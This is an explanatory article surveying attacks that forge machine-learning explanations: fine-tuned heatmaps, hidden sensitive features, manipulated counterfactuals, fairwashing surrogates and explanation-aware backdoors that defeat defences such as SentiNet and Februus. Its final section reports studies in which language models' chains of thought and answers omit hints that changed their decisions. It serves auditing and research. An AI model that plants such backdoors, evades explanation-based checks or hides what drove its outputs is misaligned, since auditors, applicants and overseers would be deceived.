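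Adding small random noise to the weights did not undo the manipulation. SmoothGrad, the averaging method, was much harder to manipulate, and doing so convincingly lowered the network's top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) by about 10 points.

### Hiding a sensitive feature

The same technique works on tables. Heo and colleagues trained a network on census data that gave race and sex high scores, then fine-tuned it until both scores had almost vanished, with essentially no loss of accuracy. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, studied this use in more detail. To hide feature j, they minimised

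L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

where L is the ordinary prediction loss, n is the number of people in the training data and xᵢⱼ is person i's value for the feature. The second term penalises the network whenever a slight change in the feature would change the loss. They used α = 3 and 100 training steps.

The penalty uses only a gradient, but it made the feature rank as less important under all six explanation methods tested, including LIME and SHAP. On the Adult Income data, where rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least, gender's average rank went from 4.5 to 12.0 under SHAP and from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME. Across four datasets and ten sensitive features, accuracy on new data fell by only 2 to 6 points, but the manipulated networks decided differently from the originals for 7% to 19% of people.

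It is harder to tell whether the networks still discriminated directly. A network can have a zero gradient for a feature and still depend on it. Suppose a bank codes gender as −1 or 1 and uses the score

f = 0.5 + 0.3 × tanh(10 × gender)

The tanh curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so one gender scores 0.2, the other scores 0.8, and the gradient is practically zero for everyone. Dimanov and colleagues think their networks did something similar, because the manipulated networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant. However, Integrated Gradients would detect this step if its path ran from one gender to the other, and so would SHAP if its background rows included both. The scores from those methods also fell, so the networks probably did rely less on the feature, at least for many people.

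Six standard measures of fairness were also inconclusive. After the attack, some models were more unfair, some were less unfair, and others had hardly changed. A model can also be unfair when a score of zero is correct. Dimanov and colleagues describe a model that ignores age and decides using one other feature. It approves both of the older people who deserve approval and refuses the only young person who does. An accurate explanation would give age a score of zero, and an auditor who took this as proof of equal treatment would be wrong even though no one had manipulated the model.

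### Changes in directions the data never take

Both attacks altered some predictions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* avoids even that with a term like the tax term from the section on changed inputs, which is zero for every real applicant. In its loan example, a logistic regression gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Tax is always 40% of income, and the bank adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model. For a man with an income of 1, in scaled units, gradient × input gives these scores:

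| Feature | Value | Score in the original model | Score in the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0.4 | 0 | −400 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In a chart of the altered scores, the two financial bars are so large that the bar for gender is too small to see. The bank could not lower the score for gender, because gender varies freely in the data, so it made the financial scores much larger. An auditor who knows that tax depends on income can add the two financial scores, get 0.1, and see the discrimination again.

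With more inputs, the attacker gains much more control. Suppose the data vary in only d independent directions out of D inputs, and the explanation's scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then, for any target explanation, there is a model that agrees with the original on all real data and whose gradient explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. For the loan file that limit is 2/3, which is too loose to guarantee a close match. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent directions, so the attacker can control nearly the whole heatmap.

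The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not how to find one. For image networks, the researchers again used fine-tuning, with a prediction loss that kept every output close to the original and a target heatmap showing the number 42. On test images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects, the forged heatmaps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One manipulated network produced forged heatmaps for plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients at the same time.

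Explanations of single neurons have the same weakness. A feature visualization is an artificial image made to show what a neuron responds to. The analyst starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the neuron more active. None of the resulting images resembles a photograph. Robert Geirhos and colleagues exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using the same idea as the detector attack on LIME and SHAP. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs in real photographs and to flowers in all other images. The classifier still works normally on photographs, but an analyst who visualizes the neuron will see a flower. Geirhos and colleagues built circuits of this kind that made visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network behaves on natural images.

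They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images. This is arguably more troubling, because even a visualization that nobody has tampered with may reveal little about how a neuron processes natural images.

### Counterfactuals that look fair

The distance between a refused applicant's file and its counterfactual measures how much effort approval would take. Auditors can compare the average effort between groups. If women's files have to change much more than men's to get a loan, the model treats women unfairly. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks that pass this test but give one group a hidden way to get approved with less effort.

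Their attack exploits the way common methods search for a counterfactual. The search starts at the applicant's file x and moves step by step to the candidate c that minimises

λ(f(c) − 1)² + d(x, c)

The first term pushes c toward approval, and the second keeps it close to x. This kind of search only moves in directions that lower the objective, so it can stop at a local minimum and miss a better one. Suppose an applicant has a value of 0 on some feature, and the bank's score is lowest at 0.1. As the feature increases from 0.1, the score rises and reaches approval at 0.5. As the feature decreases from 0.1, the score rises slowly and reaches approval only at −10. If λ is large enough, a search starting at 0 moves toward −10 and reports a change of 10. A search starting at 0.2 moves the other way and finds approval at 0.5, a change of only 0.5 for the applicant.

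Slack and colleagues create such valleys in two stages. They first train the network together with one small change δ, the same for everybody in the favoured group, so that the network stays accurate and approves refused members of that group once δ is added to their files. Then they fix δ and train the network further to make the changes that explanations recommend equally large on average for the two groups without δ, but small for the favoured group with it. In one illustration, δ adds half a year to a man's age.

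For Communities and Crime, the table shows the average size of the change needed to get the favourable outcome, a low predicted risk of violent crime. The protected group is communities whose residents are mostly Black. Each row gives the results for a network trained to deceive one search method.

| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Other communities with δ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
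| Wachter et al. | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1× |
| Sparse version of Wachter et al. | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3× |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5× |

For the first three methods, an auditor would see almost no difference between the groups. DiCE left a gap of 7, which might attract attention. On German Credit, δ only about halved the changes applicants would need to make, probably because the search used 7 features there instead of 99. For two of the four methods on that dataset, δ totalled more than two standard deviations across the seven features, which is a lot to alter in a loan file without anyone noticing. The manipulated networks were at most about 3 points less accurate than ordinary ones.

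The published results do not give costs for the protected group with δ added. If the shortcut also works for that group, the bank discriminates by choosing which applicants to tell about it or whose files to quietly adjust.

The attack also depends on the auditor using a search that the bank has prepared for. Slack and colleagues argue that this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests, but they did not examine whether a network trained against one method also deceives another. Starting the search from a randomly shifted copy of the file reduced the advantage on Communities and Crime from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated network's accuracy dropped to 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller network also helped, though cutting the network to a quarter of its parameters lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. The attack does not apply to some counterfactual methods, because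 they do not move downhill from the applicant's file.

### Backdoors that forge the explanation too

Fine-tuning of the kind that Heo and colleagues used alters every explanation, so the manipulation is always visible. A backdoor alters the explanation only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. It also saves the attacker from crafting a new perturbation for each input, which took Noppel about 90 seconds for ten images on a consumer graphics card. Adding a ready-made trigger takes almost no time.

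To plant the backdoor, he fine-tunes a clean network on a mixture of ordinary images and copies that contain the trigger. For every image the loss is

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × distance between the explanation and its target

Ordinary images keep their correct label, and their target is the heatmap from the clean network. The three types of attack differ in what the attacker assigns to the triggered copies:

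| Attack type | Label for triggered images | Target heatmap for triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | The correct class | A shape the attacker chose, such as a square |
| Dual | The attacker's class | A chosen shape, or the clean heatmap inverted |
| Explanation-preserving | The attacker's class | The clean network's heatmap for the same image without the trigger |

ReLUs cause the same difficulty here as in attacks on inputs, so Noppel replaces them with smooth units during fine-tuning and restores them afterwards.

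He tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, using a clean network that was 91.9% accurate. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. The prediction-preserving attack used a square as the target heatmap. Relevance-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the activation maps by relevance scores instead of gradients.

| Explanation method | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Distance from clean heatmap, without trigger | Distance from target, with trigger |
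|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 91.7% | 81.6% | 0.603 | 0.120 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 89.3% | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 88.8% | 0.114 | 0.057 |

A user of such a network sees normal accuracy, because accuracy drops only on images with the trigger. Plain gradients were the hardest to forge without being noticed, because the manipulated network's heatmaps for ordinary images differed greatly from the originals. Someone with a copy of the clean network could detect this by comparing the two.

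Noppel reports that the attacks work for all three explanation methods. In his illustrations of the dual and explanation-preserving attacks, the trigger moves almost all the probability from the correct class to the attacker's. One network can hold several triggers, each with its own target heatmap. One version of the attack forged explanations from three methods at once, so choosing a method at random would not necessarily protect an auditor.

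Viering and colleagues had earlier done the reverse. Baniecki and Biecek report that Viering's team altered a network's weights so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps were false by default, and added a trigger that restores the original explanations. An insider who knew the trigger could therefore still use them.

Noppel's first case study concerns defences that rely on explanations. In a network with an ordinary backdoor, the trigger determines the prediction, so Grad-CAM tends to highlight it. A defence called SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region and tests its effect on clean images. Another, Februus, removes the highlighted region and fills the hole with a generative model, which should leave a harmless picture. Noppel got past both by training the network to highlight a different part of the image. SentiNet then tests the wrong region, and Februus replaces it and leaves the trigger in place.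 The defences fail only because they use the heatmap to find the trigger, which still causes the prediction.

The second case study is a dual attack on an Android malware detector trained on the Drebin collection of apps. When a malicious app contains the trigger, the detector classifies it as harmless and the explanation highlights features typical of harmless apps. An analyst who consults the explanation in a doubtful case would find apparent support for the wrong verdict. Someone would have to tamper with the detector first, but the malware's author could then reuse the trigger in other apps.

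### Why poisoned data alone rarely suffices

All these attackers write the loss function themselves. An attacker who only supplies training data has to get the same result while the victim trains the model normally. Zhang, Gao and Su attempted this in 2021 by surrounding chosen examples with poisoned ones, which changed the explanations of the chosen examples. Noppel notes that the process is resource-intensive and affects only a few examples.

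One master's student tried to plant a full backdoor through the training data, using a technique called gradient alignment. Before each training step, the attacker slightly alters the images in the batch until the victim's ordinary loss would push the weights in the same direction as the attacker's two-part loss. This took about 100 optimisation steps per batch and left the labels correct. The attack worked in some settings but failed on a different model of graphics card.

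The attack also failed when the victim trained on the batches in a different order. Random changes to the images during training, which developers commonly make, weakened it substantially. The likely reason is that the attacker prepares each batch for the exact weights the network should have at that step. Tiny rounding differences between graphics cards add up over thousands of steps, so the network's weights no longer match those the later batches were prepared for.

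An attacker can avoid the difficulty with what Noppel calls a composite attack. The attacker first poisons the training data to plant an ordinary backdoor that controls only the prediction. Later, when submitting an image with the trigger, they add a faint perturbation, computed for that image, that repairs the heatmap. Computing a perturbation for each image makes this slower than a pure backdoor.

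Data suppliers may also have a more direct way to manipulate explanations. Some developers train networks on examples that come with correct explanations, for instance so that a classifier uses the object instead of the background. The loss for this training has the same two parts as the loss for the attacks in this section. Noppel points out that anyone who can falsify those explanations could steer the network's heatmaps, and that even correct explanations might teach a network to produce the right heatmap without changing what it relies on.

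### Who has the necessary access

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Who plausibly could |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that steers heatmaps, hides a feature or fools feature visualizations | The network's weights and suitable training data | The model's owner, a developer, a vendor |
| Manipulated counterfactuals | The weights, knowledge of the auditor's search method, and a way to give δ to favoured people | The firm that makes the decisions |
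| Explanation-aware backdoor | The training process, and later a way to place the trigger in an input | A vendor, a cloud training service or an intruder, with someone to submit inputs |
| Poisoned training data | The data and, for a full backdoor, almost every detail of the training run | A data supplier in principle, but hardly in practice |

Pachl and colleagues likewise see developers and malicious insiders as the likely attackers, because altering a model takes both expertise and access. For backdoors, Noppel also lists people who publish or sell trained networks. A bank that downloads a backdoored network could itself be a victim and unknowingly pass false explanations on to its customers.

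The bank is a more dangerous attacker than an intruder in one respect, because it decides what the auditor receives. Comparing the network's explanations before and after fine-tuning would expose most of these attacks, but Heo and colleagues observe that owners typically disclose neither the original model nor the training data. A bank with something to hide has good reason to submit only the fine-tuned model.

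## Replacing the true explanation with a convenient one

A bank that controls the whole system can keep a discriminatory model without retraining it and give the auditor an explanation of a different model. It can also run several explanation methods on the real model and hand over whichever result suits the bank.

### A fairer stand-in for the real model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "fairwashing" for presenting an unfair model as fair with a misleading explanation. In the paper's scenario, a group of people complain about a company's decisions, and the company has to explain how it made them. It responds with a surrogate, which is a common and legitimate kind of explanation. This surrogate is a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the outcome.

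The company wants a list that agrees with its real model but treats the groups more equally. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the list and the model give the same decision. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The search minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where β sets how much fairness counts and λ keeps the list short. The company labels the complainants' files with the real model's decisions and finds the best list. It then bans one of the conditions in that list, searches again, and repeats this until it has 50 candidates. In the experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues kept the lists with at most half the model's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

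| Dataset | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance put gender second in the Adult Income model and last in the rule list. On COMPAS, race fell from fifth in the model to thirteenth in the rule list.

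Explaining one decision at a time is even easier, because the list has to agree with the model only about the person who complained. Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness in this case among the people most similar to the complainant. They tried this for 2,634 women in the Adult Income dataset who had received unfavourable decisions, and found a list with zero unfairness for each.

High fidelity is weak evidence of honesty because a surrogate can hide a lot of unfairness by changing a few decisions. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 0.2. A surrogate that approves ten more women halves the gap and agrees with the bank on 190 of the 200 people, or 95%. In general, reducing the gap by δ requires changing at most δ/2 of all decisions. For COMPAS that limit is 4.5%, so most of the 25% disagreement in the table probably came from the rule list being too simple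 to imitate the model.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured the trade-off more thoroughly, using 300 limits on unfairness, four types of model and four definitions of fairness. A logistic regression surrogate could always have less than half the model's unfairness while keeping fidelity above 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 92% on Adult Income, 90% on Taiwanese credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. Surrogates fitted without a fairness limit had only slightly higher fidelity. The credit-card result is the least impressive, because those models had gaps of at most 0.04 to begin with. COMPAS was a harder test, with gaps of 0.24 to 0.28 in the rate of positive predictions.

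In the 2019 experiments, fidelity dropped slightly for people outside the group that complained, which offered a possible way to detect false explanations. But the follow-up found that the drop was usually too small to be convincing evidence. The surrogates also matched models they weren't built for. One built for a neural network on Adult Income had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model, so a bank could keep using the same false explanation after updating its model.

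Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the real model is fair. But this calculation requires the real model's decisions, and an auditor who has those can compare the groups' approval rates without a surrogate.

### One applicant with one answer

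A refused applicant usually sees only one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that runs its model on its own servers to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives a different reason. They prove that an applicant with a single explanation can never expose the lie.

The proof requires even a lying company to give an explanation that is true of the applicant's file and consistent with the decision. After reaching a decision, the company builds a second classifier that uses only permitted features and gives the same decision for this one file. Such a classifier always exists, since half of all possible yes-or-no classifiers on those features give that decision. The company then explains the second classifier instead of the one it used, and everything the applicant can check is correct.

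Le Merrer and Trédan show how to do this with a decision tree. Suppose the bank refuses people in group 1 with a debt above 5 and people in group 0 with a debt above 20. An applicant from group 1 has a debt of 15. The bank deletes the question about group and keeps the branch this applicant followed, which leaves the rule "refuse if debt is above 5". A customer from group 0 with the same debt gets a loan, along with the explanation that their debt is below 20.

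The two customers could discover the deception by comparing letters. Le Merrer and Trédan call two files an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. Such a pair proves that the model used something other than the permitted features, and every model that relies on a forbidden feature has at least one such pair. The proof assumes that the files contain all the features the model uses and that the model doesn't change between the two decisions.

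To see how hard these pairs are to find, the researchers trained 30 neural networks on German Credit. They took 50 files and replaced four sensitive features (employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner) with the values from each of the other files. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and status changed it in 0.27%. At these rates, a tester would need 107 pairs when all four features are replaced, and 1,704 when only sex and status is, for 99% confidence of finding an incoherent one. These figures follow from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the probability of finding at least one incoherent pair among n pairs if each has a chance p of being incoherent. The researchers give 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%.

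No applicant can submit that many files, and the company can limit how many queries it accepts, but a regulator could do it easily. Severe discrimination takes fewer files to find. Suppose the bank approves half of the favoured group and, on otherwise identical files, 40% of the other group, and nobody is rejected for being in the favoured group. Then switching the group on a file changes the decision a tenth of the time, and 44 pairs give a 99% chance of finding the discrimination. This test compares only the decisions and does not use the explanations.

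Customers could also pool their explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that this can take a very large number of queries, particularly when the files have many features. The number depends on how local the explanations are, probably because an explanation valid only for people almost identical to its recipient seldom applies to another customer, so it rarely contradicts another explanation.

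No one knows how often companies do this. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a 2018 study that found Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular advertisements were incomplete and sometimes misleading. This finding doesn't show that Facebook meant to deceive anyone.

### Choosing among correct explanations

A more careful provider can choose a convenient explanation without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou) describes three ways to do this without changing the data or the model. The provider can switch to another explanation method, change the settings or software of the same method, or, when a method produces several explanations, pick among them. LIME, for example, samples randomly, so the provider can rerun it until it gives a convenient explanation.

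Counterfactual methods gave different explanations of why one person in an Australian dataset was refused credit. One method changed only the person's other investments, from 0 to 24. Another changed only whether the person had a bank account. A third changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank that wanted to keep sex out of the discussion could use either of the first two. Some software also lets the provider list the features that may appear in the explanation.

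A bank can also usually cite a respectable reason for the counterfactual it prefers, because methods that optimise different criteria can give widely different results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists three common criteria: a good counterfactual should be close to the original file, resemble a realistic case and change few features.

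Goethals and colleagues sort the motives into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money. The table gives examples of each.

| What the provider selects | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Double your income" instead of "belong to another group" | A bank that discriminates | The applicant, who has no grounds to complain |
| Human error instead of a design flaw after a crash | The maker of a self-driving car | The person blamed, and future passengers |
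| Language skills instead of government support, in a model of how well immigrants integrate | A campaign for stricter immigration rules | Immigrants, and voters who take the explanation as a full account |
| Easy changes for some applicants and impossible ones for others | A lender or employer that wants to keep certain people out | Those people, even if the model treats them equally |
| A missing skill, next to an advertisement for a course | The provider and the advertiser | An applicant for whom another change would have been easier |
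| The factors that favour an expensive treatment, or a cheap one | A hospital, or an insurer | The patient |

These scenarios are hypothetical. The fourth creates discrimination even when the model has none, so an audit of the model alone would miss it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) had already warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations of this kind give decision makers unchecked power. Goethals and colleagues borrow their example of a lender. Because a loan decision is rarely just yes or no, the lender can recommend the changes that lead to the most profitable interest rate.

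### Does any explanation count as the right one?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations by whether the people giving and receiving an explanation have the same interests. In a cooperative context, such as a team debugging its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, and having several to choose from can help. In an adversarial context, such as a loan refusal, the bank benefits from an explanation that the applicant can't contest.

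Bordt and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, because the company that builds a skin-cancer detector wants to help the doctors who use it. But Goethals and colleagues note that hospitals and device makers have reason to conceal their mistakes after an operation goes wrong. The same explanation software can therefore be used in both cooperative and adversarial settings, depending on what is at stake when someone asks for an explanation.

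Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial contexts. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, challenge it or do better next time, and all three require the explanation to be true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so an examiner has no standard for rejecting one plausible explanation in favour of another. A bank, for example, can exploit this by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the reference data or even the model.

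Their experiments show that this gives the bank a lot of freedom. A common type of model trained on German Credit had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For one typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model built from decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. On breast-cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

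Some explanations can be verified, although the argument is right that there is no single correct one. Anyone with access to the model and the reference data can recompute a SHAP score. All 100 counterfactuals can be true at once, and an examiner can check each one by running the changed file through the model. Some claims about reasons are false, such as a bank's denial that it uses group when changing only an applicant's group reverses the decision.

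Because there is no ground truth to check against, a bank can select whichever true explanation suits it, but it can still be caught inventing one if somebody can query the model. Selection is enough to defeat an applicant who wants to contest discrimination, because even a biased bank can usually find a true counterfactual about income. Bordt and colleagues are right about this central case. Their argument is weaker for an applicant who only wants the loan, since a counterfactual chosen to suit the bank still shows one way to get it, if the bank honours it. Popoola and Sheppard go further and call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations. The evidence supports this where the provider chooses the explanation and benefits from the choice.

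### Taking the choice away from the provider

One remedy is to fix the explanation method in advance. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, after hearing from the people affected. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their method and settings. If the rules also fixed the random numbers, rerunning LIME would not help the bank. But the bank would still choose its model and perhaps the reference data, and it could prepare for a published method, as Slack and colleagues did when they trained networks to deceive a particular counterfactual search.

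Another option is to let the auditor compute the explanations. With access to the code and training data, she can rule out rigged software and try other settings. But Bordt and colleagues doubt that she could prove the bank was wrong to choose one accurate model over another. They also argue that once she can query the model, she should ignore the explanations and examine the decisions directly.

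In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, which is some reason to keep them. However, the theoretical benefit varied greatly between methods, and the worst-case results were pessimistic. The paper leaves auditing with incorrect explanations to future work, so an auditor might save effort with explanations she computes herself, but she can't count on the same benefit from those the bank supplies.

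Testing decisions directly avoids the dispute over which explanation is right, but the bank may give the auditor different decisions from those it gives its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, point out that companies often provide a special interface for audits and could connect it to a fairer model. An auditor who uses only that interface cannot detect the switch, however many queries she makes.

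Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's answers with a second source that the company can't tailor to them, such as the website customers use. In a simulation on the Adult Income dataset, the company's real model gave women a favourable result only 24% as often as men, far below the usual 80% threshold. The company could pass the audit by changing about a third of women's unfavourable answers on the audit interface. The second source didn't record gender, so the auditor guessed it from the last letter of each person's first name, which was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses would create some mismatches even if the company were honest, so the auditor looked for more mismatches than these errors could explain. They report that using 127 of the auditor's 750 queries for cross-checking gave a 70% chance of catching the company and a 5% risk of accusing an honest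 one. More cross-checking improves detection but leaves fewer queries for measuring fairness.

The auditor has to get the error rate of her guesses from an independent source, such as a census. If the company supplied the rate, it could exaggerate it and pass off its altered answers as errors. The company also must not recognise her when she uses the public website. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, but a discrepancy alone doesn't prove intent. Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees that the audited model is the one in use.

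Testing a bank's decisions can reveal discrimination, but a refused applicant can't learn from those tests what to change. Goethals and colleagues note that loan applicants can benefit from receiving several explanations instead of one. Providing several would also make it harder for the bank to show only the explanation that suits it, unless the bank chose the whole set.

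## When language models explain themselves in words

The explanations so far came from procedures applied to a model. A language model can also write out its own reasons. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read each applicant's file and recommend approval or refusal. The model might write a rationale after its recommendation, or it might work through the case in written steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

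Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as an account of how it decided. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers built a method or a safety argument that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's computation. The share was 40% for medical AI, but that was only 14 of 35 papers.

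### Why the text is not a readout

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it runs a calculation on all the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. If the loan officer asks why the model recommended refusing the loan, it generates the answer the same way, as a likely continuation of the conversation. Nothing in this process ensures that the answer describes the calculations that produced the recommendation.

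A rationale written after the recommendation cannot have influenced it. A chain of thought can, because the model takes its own steps as input when it generates the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write this as two draws from a model M, first the chain c and then the answer y:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

The input x appears in both, so something in the applicant's file can affect the answer through the written steps, directly, or in both ways. A direct effect may leave no trace in the text.

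Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model's explanation of simple arithmetic did not match its computation. The researchers traced the internal features Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Some features performed parts of the calculation, while others worked like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup table. It presumably gave this description because most people would explain the sum that way.

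Barez and colleagues attribute such gaps to the architecture. A language model's components work in parallel, and several routes may lead to the same answer, but a series of sentences can follow only one. In another experiment they cite, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144 did not change the answer. Models also make mistakes in the text that don't affect the answer. For example, a chain of thought might give a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then use the correct value, 13, to add up the sides without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues consider the architectural explanation likely but unproven, because most of the evidence about parallel routes comes from small models.

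A faithful explanation does not have to report every calculation. Barez and colleagues ask that the answer depend on the stated steps and that no critical cause be missing. They also ask for sound logic, which fits poorly with the other conditions, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning would be faithful.

### Planting a hint

Testers usually check whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause by adding one to the input and seeing whether the explanation mentions it. For example, a bank's language model might recommend approving an applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $10,000, citing the steady income. The tester adds the line "The branch manager thinks this applicant should be refused" to the file and runs the model again. The model now recommends refusal, but its explanation leaves out the manager's opinion and says that the debt would leave little margin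 if the applicant's income fell.

Every statement in the new text may be true, and a loan officer would find it reasonable. But the first file contained the same debt. Only the manager's opinion is new, so if the model keeps approving the unaltered file when the tester repeats the run, the opinion must have caused the refusal. The tester then checks whether the text mentions it. Over many files, the result is

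faithfulness rate = changed answers whose text acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

If the hint turns 30 of 100 approvals into refusals and the text acknowledges the manager in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. The other 70 files are left out because the hint had no visible influence on them.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

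Reasoning models did better, but not well enough to be relied on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

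### Measurements from 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended Anthropic's test to 12 reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions about academic subjects and graduate-level science. For each question, Young picked a wrong answer at random and made all six hints point to it. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer from a different one. Models switched in 10,276 cases across the five text hints. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options, changed only 186 answers.

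Two automated methods then evaluated the chains of thought. In the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text depended on the hint to reach the answer. The other searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgment of the hint, and passed only the remaining texts to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
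|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

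The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from texts that mention the professor but then argue for the answer on other grounds. These texts mention the hint without saying that it determined the answer. That could be enough for an auditor who only wants to know what the model saw, but not for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

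By the stricter judge, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so Young considers training method and model family better predictors.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard, and that the provider may have updated the model. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact hints and judge, and it is safer to compare rates within one study than between studies. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2%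 of helpful ones. Rates from misleading hints may therefore overstate how often models acknowledge a shortcut in the ordinary case, where it leads to the right answer.

The models mentioned the hint less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. A keyword search found signs of it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, though a short answer omits most of the reasoning in any case. Either way, a bank that sends an applicant only the final answer withholds the text more likely to mention the cause of the decision.

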